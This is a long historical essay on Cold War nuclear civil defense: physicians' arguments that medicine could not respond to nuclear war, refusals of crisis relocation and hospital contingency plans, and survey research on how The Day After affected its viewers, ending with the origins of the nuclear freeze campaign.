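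The British government's booklet *Protect and Survive*, which went on public sale in 1980, told people to stay at home and explained how to build an "inner refuge" by leaning doors against an inside wall and weighing them down with bags of earth or sand. Families were to spend most of the first two days in the refuge and two weeks indoors. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*. Officials had long known how little hospitals could do. Young (2018) quotes a 1958 government booklet admitting that a nuclear attack would leave "far more injured people than even the expanded hospital service could cope with".

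### Refusals

By June 1982, 39 American communities had rejected key parts of the civil defense program, mostly crisis relocation. They equaled only about one percent of the number of plans FEMA wanted, but they included New York, Houston, San Francisco and Seattle. In two of the four FEMA regions the auditors visited, state planners kept writing plans against the wishes of local governments.

Local governments' indifference was probably a bigger obstacle to civil defense planning than their refusal to take part. Most cooperated with the planners but then did little to make the finished plans usable. GAO found that local officials cared more about floods and industrial accidents than about nuclear attack.

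Hospitals also argued over the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System, a Defense Department plan in which civilian hospitals would promise beds for American soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. The Association of the United States Army's *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* (1982) put the military's own supply at 18,000 beds. The department wanted commitments for another 50,000 because planners expected heavy casualties early in a war in Europe.

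Cambridge City Hospital in Massachusetts rejected the plan in November 1981, the first Harvard-affiliated hospital to do so. A member of its planning board said that taking part "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear" (Baughman, 1981, *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*). San Francisco's archbishop, John Quinn, had addressed the medical side of war preparations in a statement that October, according to *The Hospital Response*, an article by the theologian Coleman on the morality of the plan. The *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a Pentagon official's defense of the plan alongside a critical statement from Physicians for Social Responsibility. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982), which reported the exchange, also noted that Bay Area hospitals were taking part in a state disaster drill that week, so they were not against preparing for disasters in general.

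The army association had a reasonable complaint, because the plan concerned soldiers wounded abroad, and without enough beds thousands of them might die untreated. Refusing made sense only to someone who expected a war in Europe to turn nuclear, or who thought that preparing for the wounded made the war more likely. Some doctors judged the hospital plan separately from plans to protect civilians in a nuclear attack. *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982) opposed plans that claimed to lessen the effects of a nuclear attack on the American public, but a note exempted the hospital system from this criticism as long as it dealt only with military casualties from abroad.

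### Why physicians thought medicine had no answer

The physicians' argument goes back to 1961. *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* (Alexander, 2013) describes how Alexander and the cardiologist Bernard Lown heard the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker speak that March about fallout from weapons tests. Within days a small group of Boston doctors was meeting in Lown's living room. They found almost nothing in the medical literature on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, so they wrote their own papers under the name Physicians for Social Responsibility. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published them in May 1962, after its editor overcame objections from board members who thought the subject was political.

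The papers described a 20-megaton bomb on Boston and an 8-megaton bomb on a nearby air base. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, more than 70 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Miller's *Chain Reactions* (2018), they estimated that two million of the area's roughly 3.5 million people would die at once and another million would need medical care. People in shelters within 15 miles would probably die too, crushed by falling buildings or suffocated as the fires used up the oxygen. Lown and two colleagues warned that the surviving doctors would face constant pleas for euthanasia. They concluded that physicians had to take up "a new area of preventive medicine, the prevention of thermonuclear war".

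Physicians for Social Responsibility faded in the late 1960s, a decade before Caldicott revived it. In 1980 Lown, the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov and several others founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), with doctors from both sides of the Cold War. In IPPNW's *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* (1981), from its first congress, members explained that they usually pictured disasters with plenty of medical help on hand, and that a nuclear war would destroy the help as well. By then the argument had five steps:

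1. A nuclear explosion over a city injures far more people than its doctors could treat even in normal times.
2. It also destroys hospitals and kills doctors and nurses, who are concentrated in city centers.
3. Little help can come from outside, because the war has struck other cities too and radiation keeps rescuers away.
4. Medicine therefore cannot do much once a nuclear war has begun.
5. When a condition has no treatment, doctors have to prevent it.

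The American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982), a position paper from a large and fairly conservative professional body, illustrates the first two steps with Detroit. Its figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for Congress. A one-megaton bomb exploded at ground level in the city would kill about 250,000 people and injure 500,000. Of the 18,000 hospital beds in and around Detroit, at most 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged. Even if all of those were empty, there would be at most one bed for every hundred injured people.

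The position paper doesn't give the number of doctors in Detroit, but it can be estimated roughly. The United States had about one active doctor for every 600 people, which would give a metropolitan area of 4.3 million about 7,000. If all of them survived unhurt, each would have about 70 injured people to treat. If the city lost doctors in the same proportion as hospital beds, about 2,000 would be left, with 250 patients each. Seeing each patient once for ten minutes would take them more than 40 hours without a break. Fewer doctors might be lost at night, when many would be at home in the suburbs. The Hiroshima bomb killed 65 of the city's 150 doctors outright and wounded most of the others, and it left 1,654 of the 1,780 nurses dead or too badly hurt to work.

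Burns would be the hardest part of the medical response. The college described a 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body. A specialist unit gave him 281 units of plasma and 147 units of red blood cells and operated on him six times, but he died on the thirty-third day. After the Detroit explosion, survivors would need about forty times the number of burn beds in the entire United States, according to *The medical implications of nuclear war*, a 1986 Institute of Medicine volume. The country had 1,346 burn beds, so more than 50,000 patients would need one.

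The radiologist Herbert Abrams made similar calculations for a nationwide attack. The Harvard Crimson's *War Aftermath Described* (1981) reported his estimate that 34 million of the survivors would be severely injured. His *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World* (1986) used FEMA's own casualty estimates to revise the figure to 32 million, and compared it with the medical resources that would remain in the country.

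| | One megaton on Detroit | Full attack on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | 500,000 | 32 million |
| Usable hospital beds | 5,000 locally, about 1.4 million nationally | 273,000 |
| Injured per doctor | About 250 locally | 663 |
| Burn beds | About 1,300 nationally | None |
| Help from outside | The rest of the country | Almost none |

Abrams calculated that a ward for the 2.1 million worst burn cases would cover about ten square miles, roughly the area of Berkeley, California. There would be 399 brain surgeons for 800,000 head injuries.

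The college concluded that medical planning for nuclear war was "futile" and that "prevention is the only reasonable medical response". But in the same paper, with the Three Mile Island accident in mind, it urged doctors to train for radiation accidents.

### Weak points in the argument

The third step, that no outside help will come, holds in a full-scale war but not after a single explosion. The bomb on Detroit would leave about 1.4 million hospital beds intact elsewhere in the country, and roughly a quarter of them, some 350,000, would normally be empty. Half a million people would be injured, but not all of them would need a bed. Moving patients would be very difficult, and burn victims would still have nowhere suitable to go. But many of the injured could be saved, so "no medical response" is too strong a claim for one bomb.

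Some versions of the argument also assumed the worst case. *A Public Health Concern*, a brochure for the public issued by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health in November 1983, imagined 20-megaton bombs on Boston, Worcester and Springfield. It counted all 8,888 doctors living around the three cities as lost, which left fewer than 2,400 for 2.2 million injured people, or more than 900 patients each. If half of the 8,888 had lived, each doctor would still have had more than 300. The conclusion holds even if more doctors survive, but it depends on three of the largest bombs in existence landing on one small state. At a 1982 meeting in London, Michael Prophet, a British health official, objected that the government could not assume the very worst in its planning.

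A shortage of burn beds also does not show that evacuation or good shelters are useless, because they prevent injuries. Abrams's estimate of 93 million survivors is about 40 percent of the population, the share that FEMA expected to survive without a working evacuation. His figures therefore apply to a war in which relocation failed or nobody tried it. The real case against relocation is that the warning, the roads and the food supply would probably have failed.

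The fifth step leads to prevention but doesn't settle how to prevent a war. FEMA also wanted to prevent one and argued that civil defense would help by persuading Soviet leaders that they could not gain from attacking, while the college recommended talks on mutual disarmament. Doctors know more than most people about burns, but not about how to deter or negotiate with the Soviet Union. Journalists raised this objection at the medical symposia, asking the speakers why doctors were talking about a political issue, as Caldicott recalled in an interview quoted by Drollette (2018).

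### What shelter can and cannot do

Abrams gives the usual rule that radiation from fallout drops to a tenth of its initial level after 7 hours and to a hundredth after 49. According to GAO's report, doses under 50 roentgens have no visible effects, doses between 50 and 200 make some people ill but should kill no one, and doses over 600 kill people within two weeks.

If fallout gives off 300 roentgens an hour one hour after an explosion, someone who spent the next day outdoors would receive about 700 roentgens and die. In a basement that blocks nine-tenths of the radiation, she would receive about 70 and probably live, at no cost and without a doctor. By the end of that day, the level outside would have dropped below 7 roentgens an hour, low enough for her to leave the area quickly.

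In a full-scale war, the same basement would not protect the roughly one third of the population in places where the fallout started at 3,000 roentgens an hour or more. The dose inside would be at least 700, which is fatal. Jones was right that the dirt around his hole would protect people much better. About 3.6 inches of packed earth halves the radiation, so three feet cuts it to about a thousandth. But the hole would not protect anyone close enough to the explosion for the blast or fire to reach them, and its occupants might have to stay near it for weeks and then find food, clean water and medicine in a ruined country.

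The value of shelter therefore depends mostly on the size of the attack. In its summary of the Detroit case, the Office of Technology Assessment found that "an alert and informed population" could have greatly reduced the casualties. This became the main consideration after the Cold War, when planners began to worry about a single terrorist bomb. In a 2002 paper for the Hudson Institute, Dworkin argued that planning was now vital because, unlike in the Cold War, the health care system could make a difference. Official American advice today is to go into the nearest solid building at once, move to the basement or the middle, and stay there for at least 24 hours unless the authorities say otherwise. Even so, doctors would have to choose whom to treat. *Health Care System Planning for and Response to a Nuclear Detonation* warns that some hospitals could have more than 1,000 casualties for each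 available operating room.

Antinuclear physicians have two replies. The first is that a single bomb is neither the only danger nor the worst. Helfand (2001) recalculated the casualties and the damage to American medicine for attacks with 2,000 and 500 Russian warheads. In 2012, IPPNW studied a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan and concluded that smoke from the burning cities could ruin harvests as far away as the United States and put more than two billion people at risk of famine. Sheltering in a basement would not protect Americans from those crop failures.

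The other reply, which is harder to assess, is that promising survival makes war easier to contemplate. This might be true of leaders, who decide whether to fight, but households that know to stay indoors for a day probably don't make war more likely. The concern applies better to a program like crisis relocation, whose sponsors presented it to Congress as part of the country's strategic forces.

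### What the message did to its audience

In fear-appeal terms, the physicians raised the perceived severity of nuclear war and lowered the perceived response efficacy of every private remedy. People who had been counting on a shelter or a hospital could now turn only to political action, and those who thought citizens could not prevent a war had no remedy at all.

Most people already expected to die in a nuclear war, so the physicians' main contribution was probably to support this belief with numbers and the authority of their profession. Miller quotes Ira Helfand, a doctor who still gives talks on nuclear war, as saying that his listeners think they already know about it, like young smokers who tell him that cigarettes are bad for them, but that their pupils dilate when he describes the details. This is consistent with telephone surveys, in which people described nuclear war vaguely. We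 can't tell from his account what the listeners did afterwards.

The physicians often asked little of the public. The college mostly wanted more education and more negotiation. The Harvard Crimson's *Experts Urge Nuclear Weapon Control* described a petition to Carter and Brezhnev that physicians circulated at the end of a symposium on a hypothetical attack on Boston. The petition declared that a nuclear war would make civil defense, medical treatment and long-term recovery impossible. Signing it had the same weakness as writing a letter to Andropov.

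Doctors and local officials had better options because the government needed their cooperation. With a single vote, a hospital board could refuse to promise beds or a city council could reject an evacuation plan, and the decision took effect at once. These were among the few antinuclear acts of the period whose success did not depend on Washington or Moscow, although they blocked only civil defense plans, not weapons.

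There is fairly good evidence that the argument recruited doctors. After the 1962 papers, Physicians for Social Responsibility grew from a few Bostonians to several hundred members across the country, and requests for copies exceeded the supply. In December 1981 the American Medical Association agreed to prepare materials on the medical consequences of nuclear war. By 1985 IPPNW had 145,000 members in forty countries, though that total combines the memberships of national organizations and is weak evidence of how committed each member was. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, which the *Wall Street Journal* called "a new low" for the committee, according to the foreword to Lown's *Prescription For Survival*.

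There is much less evidence about the public. No study seems to have compared people who heard the physicians' message with similar people who did not, so it is hard to tell how much the physicians added to the growing pessimism about survival. Frank doubted the effect of medical journal articles on the arms race, as he did that of rallies.

Civil defense budgets don't clearly show an effect either. FEMA asked for $252.3 million for 1983, and Congress gave it $147.9 million. But that was up from $128.8 million in 1982, so funding rose during the years when the physicians were most active. Congress had also given civil defense little money since the mid-1960s, when few doctors were campaigning against it.

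Supporters of civil defense thought pessimism about it did harm. In a House debate in October 1981, Representative Larry McDonald of Georgia complained that the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it, had convinced "the man in the street that there is no use in civil defense". He was attacking a military doctrine, but the physicians spread the same belief, and it can lead to deaths. After a single explosion, someone who is sure that nothing helps may stand outside watching the cloud instead of sheltering in a basement that would have saved her.

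A speaker can explain both that shelter works against fallout from one bomb and that no shelter or hospital could cope with thousands. Experiments on fear appeals suggest that the first statement would strengthen the second rather than weaken it, since frightening messages had larger effects when they included an action that works. But those experiments measured whether people took the action the message recommended. Here, people might take shelter more seriously without becoming any more likely to write to Congress.

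### The new UN and WHO studies

The World Health Organization (WHO) agreed with the physicians in the 1980s. Its report *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (second edition, 1987) concluded that health services could not cope and that prevention was the only answer. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, asked the organization to update this work.

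The United Nations is doing a broader study, its first of nuclear war since the 1980s, according to Kause and colleagues. The General Assembly approved it by a large majority in December 2024, with France, Russia and Britain voting against. A panel of 21 scientists is examining the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war at every scale from local to global, and is due to report in 2027.

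## What The Day After did to its viewers

On the evening of Sunday, November 20, 1983, ABC showed The Day After to about 100 million people. The film covered much the same material as the talks physicians had been giving one hall at a time. Hardly anyone had measured how those talks changed their audiences, but psychologists and pollsters around the country had questionnaires ready for the broadcast.

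*The Day After* resembled a physician's lecture partly because its writer, Edward Hume, drew on the same material. His sources included a book by Helen Caldicott, a short film by Physicians for Social Responsibility and the congressional study that described a bomb on Detroit, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. About 46 percent of American homes with a television had the film on, a record for a television movie. Some researchers put the audience at over 80 million rather than 100 million, which would still be a third of the country.

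### What the film showed and left out

The film follows people in Kansas City and nearby Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis over Berlin gets worse on the news. A surgeon goes to work, a farm family prepares for a daughter's wedding, and airmen argue at a missile base. Then American missiles launch from the fields, and Soviet missiles arrive minutes later. People turn into skeletons and vanish. Survivors lose their hair and teeth, loot, and fill mass graves. The government tells farmers to scrape off the poisoned topsoil and plant again. Squatters kill the farm family's father, and in the last scene the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his house. The film ends with a statement that a real attack would be worse.

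ABC described the film as apolitical, which made it easier to sell to nervous advertisers. The filmmakers turned down the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union, but they also cut a reference to the Pershing missiles. Viewers could not easily tell which side had launched first. No character takes a position on nuclear weapons. The characters follow the crisis on television, and MERIP's *From the Editors* (1983) called their dependence on television "frustrating and fruitless". The film therefore conveyed how severe a nuclear war would be but offered no way to make one less likely.

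### Predictions of panic and conversion

Almost everyone who commented before the broadcast expected a large effect on viewers. According to Powell, the publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and commentators on the left also worried about despair. Psychiatrists' and pediatricians' associations issued warnings, and some psychiatrists said that nobody should watch alone. The Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff to deal with the psychological effects. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the next day.

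Antinuclear campaigners expected *The Day After* to win converts. One told the *New York Times* that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue", and according to Hackett's *The Campaign Against 'Amerika'*, freeze activists prepared for a rush of recruits. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

The White House was worried too. Ronald Reagan had already seen the film, which left him "greatly depressed" (Craig, 2023). Hopkins (1983), who directed the White House Office of Policy Information, had watched an advance screening and expected the film to have a significant effect on public opinion. In a November 3 memo, which the Reagan Library keeps in a folder titled *The Day After*, he proposed that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before the film, when the speech could reach its viewers without attracting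 more of them.

In Hopkins's draft, Reagan would warn Americans not to let horror turn into "feelings of helplessness or despair". He would then describe his proposals to cut long-range missiles and remove missiles from Europe, and his hope of one day shooting missiles down in flight. He would also argue against the freeze, saying that everything in the film could still happen if both sides froze their arsenals at their present size. The draft is a complete fear appeal, with ABC's film as the threat and the administration's policies as the remedy, which required viewers only to keep supporting the president.

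Hopkins also advised conservatives not to attack ABC, the film's politics or its weak dialogue and plotting, because anyone who had seen it would think such complaints trivial. Others in the administration favored a more aggressive response. Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, describes a three-part White House plan to defend deterrence, put senior officials on television and accuse critics of communist sympathies.

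### The guides, the phone number and the panel

ABC worked with a New York nonprofit on a viewing guide, which freeze groups adapted for their viewing parties. Before the film, viewers using the guide were to consider which book, film or news report had most shaped their views on nuclear war, and whether Americans worried about too many things that never happen. Afterwards, they were to consider whether they had practical skills that would make them "an asset in time of crisis". This last question was odd because it suited someone planning to survive a nuclear war, and nearly everybody in the film dies.

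One campaign group licensed the toll-free number 800-NUCLEAR from an entrepreneur so that viewers could call for information. It planned to advertise the number during the film, but learned in late September that ABC would not run the advertisement during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards. Freeze leaders also wanted local advertisements to carry local numbers, answered by local organizers.

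As soon as the film ended, ABC went live to a special edition of *Viewpoint*. Ted Koppel, the host, began by assuring viewers that Lawrence, Kansas City, Chicago and Moscow were still there. He then interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who said that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable and that the administration wanted fewer weapons. The panelists were Robert McNamara, Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft, Carl Sagan, the conservative writer William F. Buckley and Elie Wiesel, a Holocaust survivor and author. Sagan said a real nuclear war would be much worse than the film, according to The Outline, while Kissinger complained about making policy by "scaring ourselves to death". Members of the studio audience had taken notes and asked the panel calm, well-informed questions.

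In the panel discussion after the film, several distinguished guests disagreed about what governments should do. They said little about what viewers themselves could do next.

### How researchers measured the effect

Researchers could not randomly assign who in the country watched the broadcast, so they mostly compared people's answers from before and after it, or compared viewers with non-viewers.

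Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports the quickest study. On the evening of the broadcast, he and his colleagues telephoned people across the country, interviewing 510 before the film and 418 after it. Little else happened in those hours, which rules out most other explanations for a change, but they measured only first reactions.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Their survey could pick up slower changes, but other events could also have affected the answers, such as the collapse of the US-Soviet missile talks the week the film aired.

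Miller and Quarles (*Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, 1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it, including some who had not watched. Steyaert (*When Imagination Defies Television*, 1985) gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and to 316 students who had not seen it. Fiske reviewed several of these studies and many others, including a panel study by the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman and a survey by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp and his colleagues.

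### Thoughts and images

Researchers agree most that the film raised the salience of nuclear war, meaning how often and how readily it came to mind. In multiple studies, people said they had thought more about nuclear war since the broadcast. Feldman and Sigelman found that the increase was largest among less-educated viewers, and that people who had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it thought about nuclear war more. The effect faded within several weeks.

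In the Knoxville survey, people who had seen the film were more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, and Miller and Quarles concluded that the film was the cause. But when interviewers asked people to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers ranked it no higher than non-viewers did. The film made people think of nuclear war sooner, but it didn't make them consider it more important relative to other problems.

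Feldman and Sigelman, and Oskamp's team, found that viewers also became more pessimistic about the aftermath of a nuclear war, including shelters, medical care, food, public order, their own survival and the chance of rebuilding the country. Young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that fiction could reach more people than news programs about the arms race. If he is right, the film reached some of the people who knew least about the subject.

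Adams found no change in how severe people thought a nuclear war would be. The results are consistent with each other if people already believed that a war would be a catastrophe and learned only the details from the film. About 70 percent of Americans had rated their own chances of survival as poor before the film aired, but many had probably never considered whether there would be any food.

### Mood and worry

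Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured distress most directly. They recruited 37 people who watched the film at a Unitarian church, in a medical school classroom or at home, and gave them standard psychological tests just before and just after. Average state anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale that runs from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility also rose. One man dropped out after writing "drained" on his questionnaire.

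Nineteen people filled in the tests again 72 hours later and mailed them back. Their average scores were:

| | Before the film | Right after | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| State anxiety | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Anxiety (checklist) | 10.1 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Depression (checklist) | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility (checklist) | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

Their mood was back to about where it had started. The other 18 never replied, and the people most upset by the film may have been the least willing to fill in another form about it. Nearly everyone in the group had been to college, and 13 were active in organizations concerned with nuclear war. The activists' scores rose no more than anyone else's.

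Daniel and colleagues compared these reactions with results from earlier experiments using other unpleasant films. Men who watched *The Day After* became more depressed than men who had watched a film about a slaughterhouse (a rise of 7.0 points, compared with 4.5). But their anxiety rose less than that of men who had watched a film about woodworking accidents (11.2 points, compared with 14.0). Daniel and colleagues suggested that viewers may have shut out the thought of so large a catastrophe, or that an accident with a saw may have seemed more likely to happen to them. Only 13 men in the comparison watched *The Day After*, too few to read much into the gap.

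Other evidence suggests that most people coped well. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), researchers telephoned parents of children aged 3 to 18 the night after the broadcast. Older children had been more upset than younger ones, which the researchers had predicted because older children respond more to ideas and younger ones more to what they see on the screen. But as far as their parents could tell, the film had not upset the children very much overall. Overpeck reports that the hotlines for distraught viewers stayed largely silent, although one operator near Washington said, "We anticipated a panic."

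Viewers' worry about nuclear war lasted longer than the bad mood the film put them in. Oskamp's team still detected the film's emotional impact a couple of weeks later. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' feelings about nuclear war had become more passive and that they had less desire to survive one.

### Opinions and the sense of influence

The film did not change what people wanted governments to do. Fiske cites 14 papers and news reports that found no effect on nuclear policy preferences, in samples from classrooms to the whole country, minutes to months after the broadcast. Adams found no change in support for a mutual freeze or in opposition to unilateral disarmament, even after allowing for age, education, sex and party.

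Part of the reason may be a ceiling effect: about 77 percent of Americans already favored a mutual freeze, which left little room for support to grow. With samples the size of Adams's, support would have had to rise by five or six points to stand out clearly from chance, so the film would have had to convert about a quarter of the remaining 23 percent in one evening. Adams could easily have missed a smaller effect. A three-point rise in an audience of 100 million would be three million people, which would have mattered to a movement that had won about 11 million votes in 1982.

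Ceiling effects can't explain everything, though. Opinion on military spending was divided, so it had room to move, but the film didn't change it either. Adams later found almost no change in opinion on spending when he polled people before and after *Amerika*, a frightening week-long ABC miniseries from 1987 about a Soviet occupation of the United States, which conservatives might have expected to help their side. According to his figures, reported by the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 45 percent thought military spending was too high before the series, 15 percent too low and 39 percent about right. Afterwards the figures among those who had watched were 42, 15 and 42.

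Fiske argues that political opinions come from people's social groups, lifelong values and formative historical events, and that television mostly reinforces the opinions people already have. Overpeck describes two families who appeared on public television's *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* after the film. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, called the film a slap in the face for complacent people. The Levys, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda. Neither family could name a specific part of the film they agreed or disagreed with.

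The one clear political change helped Reagan. Adams asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, his likely Democratic opponent, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. The share of respondents who refused to single out either man rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent after it. An 11-point rise is very unlikely to be chance in samples of that size. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the journal version of the same study, calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Shultz may also have contributed, since he appeared on screen within minutes of the film's end and told viewers that the administration agreed with them. However, viewers who refused to blame Reagan did not necessarily support him.

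The studies disagree about the film's effect on political efficacy. Fiske concluded that it had essentially none, while Schofield and Pavelchak reported that people's sense of personal efficacy fell. The fall may reflect the collapse of the missile talks that week, or the findings may differ because of the questions used. No study that Fiske reviewed found a rise in efficacy, although most people started with little of it and had plenty of room to gain more.

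### Calls and letters

Thousands of people telephoned the White House after the film, and its operators needed a day to count the calls. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly in support. These numbers are small for an audience of 100 million, and ABC's total amounts to one call for every 100,000 viewers. In a 1985 article in *American Psychologist*, Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the film had not set off a wave of letters and phone calls to politicians, broadcasters or the press. Crossen and colleagues also checked counseling services and antinuclear groups and found no new crusade.

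Some viewers did act, calling an antinuclear toll-free number they had seen on television and contacting Physicians for Social Responsibility and similar groups. Most wanted information and were not offering to join. In Lawrence, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil, but local campaigners had organized it in advance and many attendees were probably already supporters.

After the film, intentions to act rose more than actions did. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people, especially those who had watched, were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities after the film than before it. Six months later, the *New York Times* interviewed high school students in New York and Chicago. One senior said that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote and that the film had something to do with it. Another student said his friends had talked about the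 film for a few days and then grown tired of it.

### The film or the publicity

Weeks of magazine covers, warnings and arguments preceded the film. In an invented example, the share of people who think about nuclear war every week rises from 20 to 35 percent among viewers and from 15 to 30 percent among people who didn't watch. Someone who surveyed only viewers would attribute their 15-point rise to the film, but the rise was just as large among people who never saw it, so the cause must be something that reached both groups.

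Researchers found that viewers and nonviewers alike reported more thoughts about nuclear war, more hopelessness and less desire to survive one. Oskamp's team attributed the temporary rise in the issue's salience to the publicity rather than to the film.

This comparison probably understates the film's effect, because nonviewers had friends, colleagues and children who had watched it. The images themselves may have had an effect. In Steyaert's results, viewers came to feel more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who hadn't watched became more favorable towards nuclear warfare. He and his colleagues suggested that the public discussion led nonviewers to think about nuclear war without seeing the horrors shown in the film. They acknowledged that most similar studies did not show the same result.

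A 1970 film provides better evidence that images can affect viewers without publicity on this scale. *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which most of the country never heard of, is a short documentary made from footage that Japanese camera crews shot after the bombings. The psychologists Donald Granberg and Norman Faye found that it made viewers more aware of the issues, raised their anxiety and reduced their desire to survive a nuclear war, but had no effect on their policy preferences. *The Day After* produced almost exactly the same pattern 13 years later.

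Comparing viewers with nonviewers is also difficult because viewers chose to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that politically confident people were more likely to watch, so a researcher who surveyed people only afterwards might conclude that the film had made them confident. Miller and Quarles found this problem in Knoxville. Viewers there had discussed nuclear issues more than nonviewers, but only because people who discussed these issues were more likely to watch.

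Publicity may also have changed how the film felt. One experiment suggested that people found it more upsetting because they had heard it would be, although Schofield and Pavelchak had doubts about this. Daniel and colleagues thought the warnings had helped viewers prepare themselves, which was one reason nobody panicked as some listeners had during the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. Both could be true if the warnings made viewers sadder and also made it clear to them that the film was fiction.

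### Why attention rose more than action

In fear-appeal terms, *The Day After* raised perceived severity, which was already near its maximum, but did not address response efficacy, which was low. Steyaert and his colleagues therefore predicted that the film would make viewers less willing to work against nuclear war, since it would frighten them without showing them a clear way to remove the threat.

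Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers' intentions to act rose even as their confidence in their own influence fell. This fits poorly with the strict version of the theory, which predicts that people will avoid the subject when a frightening threat comes with no remedy. It fits better with the larger pooled analyses, in which fear has a modest effect even without an efficacy statement.

Viewers wanted to do something but had no particular action to take. Calling the toll-free number was one of the few actions anyone offered them, and some people did. Asking for information also makes sense for someone who accepts that a danger is real but doesn't know what would reduce it. The White House and ABC got calls for a similar reason, since their numbers were easy to find and a call took a few minutes. Doing more meant finding a group and going to a meeting, and the issue's salience, which might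 have motivated viewers to go, faded within weeks.

Alternatively, a remedy might have made little difference. Fiske points out that single media events rarely change political behavior, whatever they contain. Both explanations predict what happened, and the studies of the 1983 broadcast can't distinguish between them because everyone saw the same film. A researcher could do so by showing some audiences only the film and others the film followed by a specific request, such as signing a local petition, and then counting signatures a month later.

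Most of the activists who had hoped for a surge of support declared success anyway. Physicians for Social Responsibility wrote that more people seemed to want to become active, but according to Overpeck it cited no research. A nurse in the movement predicted that the film would divide the movement's history into "B.C. and A.D."

### Other nuclear films

In September 1984 the BBC broadcast *Threads*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Sheffield. It follows the survivors further than *The Day After* does, through nuclear winter and into the next generation. Like the American film, it shows the severity of the war at length and offers viewers no remedy. The results for *The Day After* may not apply to *Threads*, because British viewers had been arguing for years about cruise missiles and the government's shelter booklet, and because no president's spokesman reassured them afterward, as one had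 reassured American viewers. Overpeck, who counts *Threads* among the main nuclear docudramas, complains that scholars have mostly analyzed the messages of such films and then assumed that audiences absorbed them.

The same temptation exists with Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), in which American officials have less than 20 minutes to respond to a single missile heading for Chicago. The film ends without revealing what the president decides. It gives its audience a strong sense of how badly the system could fail but offers them nothing to do about it. In July 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published essays on films about nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) presents them as a discussion of whether such films have raised awareness or inspired activism.

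Answering that question for a new film would be harder than it was in 1983. Adams could telephone people at six o'clock and again at eleven because the whole audience watched at the same time. Streaming viewers watch on different days over many weeks, while also following other news, and those who choose the film are likely to be interested already. But a researcher today could randomly invite some people to watch and others to wait, which was almost impossible when half the country's adults were about to see the film on the same night.

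## How the freeze campaign gave people something to do

Viewers who wanted to act after seeing *The Day After* could have joined a freeze campaign that was already more than three years old. It had a specific demand and thousands of local groups that could tell newcomers how to press for it. Randall Forsberg, the arms analyst who wrote the freeze proposal, had planned it with such people in mind. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg* (1987), she recalled arguing in December 1979 that people who looked only at the danger of nuclear war became depressed and hopeless. She thought a concrete first step would give them "something to work for".

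In effect she was proposing a fear appeal that included both the threat and the remedy. While the campaign was still growing, Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quoted her saying much the same, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". This makes it less likely that she reshaped her reasoning in hindsight when she looked back after eight years.

### The demand and the objections it answered

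In 1968 Forsberg took a temporary job as a typist at a new peace research institute in Stockholm, and what she typed shocked her into making arms control her life's work. According to a book from Macmillan, she learned there that talks on a test ban had broken down because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three, and she wondered why nobody had compromised on five.

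In her 1979 speech to a peace conference of about 600 people, she said that the movement's demands ranged from stopping a single new weapon to total disarmament. She argued that neither the small demands nor the utopian ones motivated anyone, and that the mixture confused the public. If all the groups united behind one demand of moderate size, she said, they could build a national movement.

Randall Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," published in April 1980, proposed a freeze on nuclear weapons and on missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. She called the freeze an essential, verifiable first step towards reducing the arsenals.

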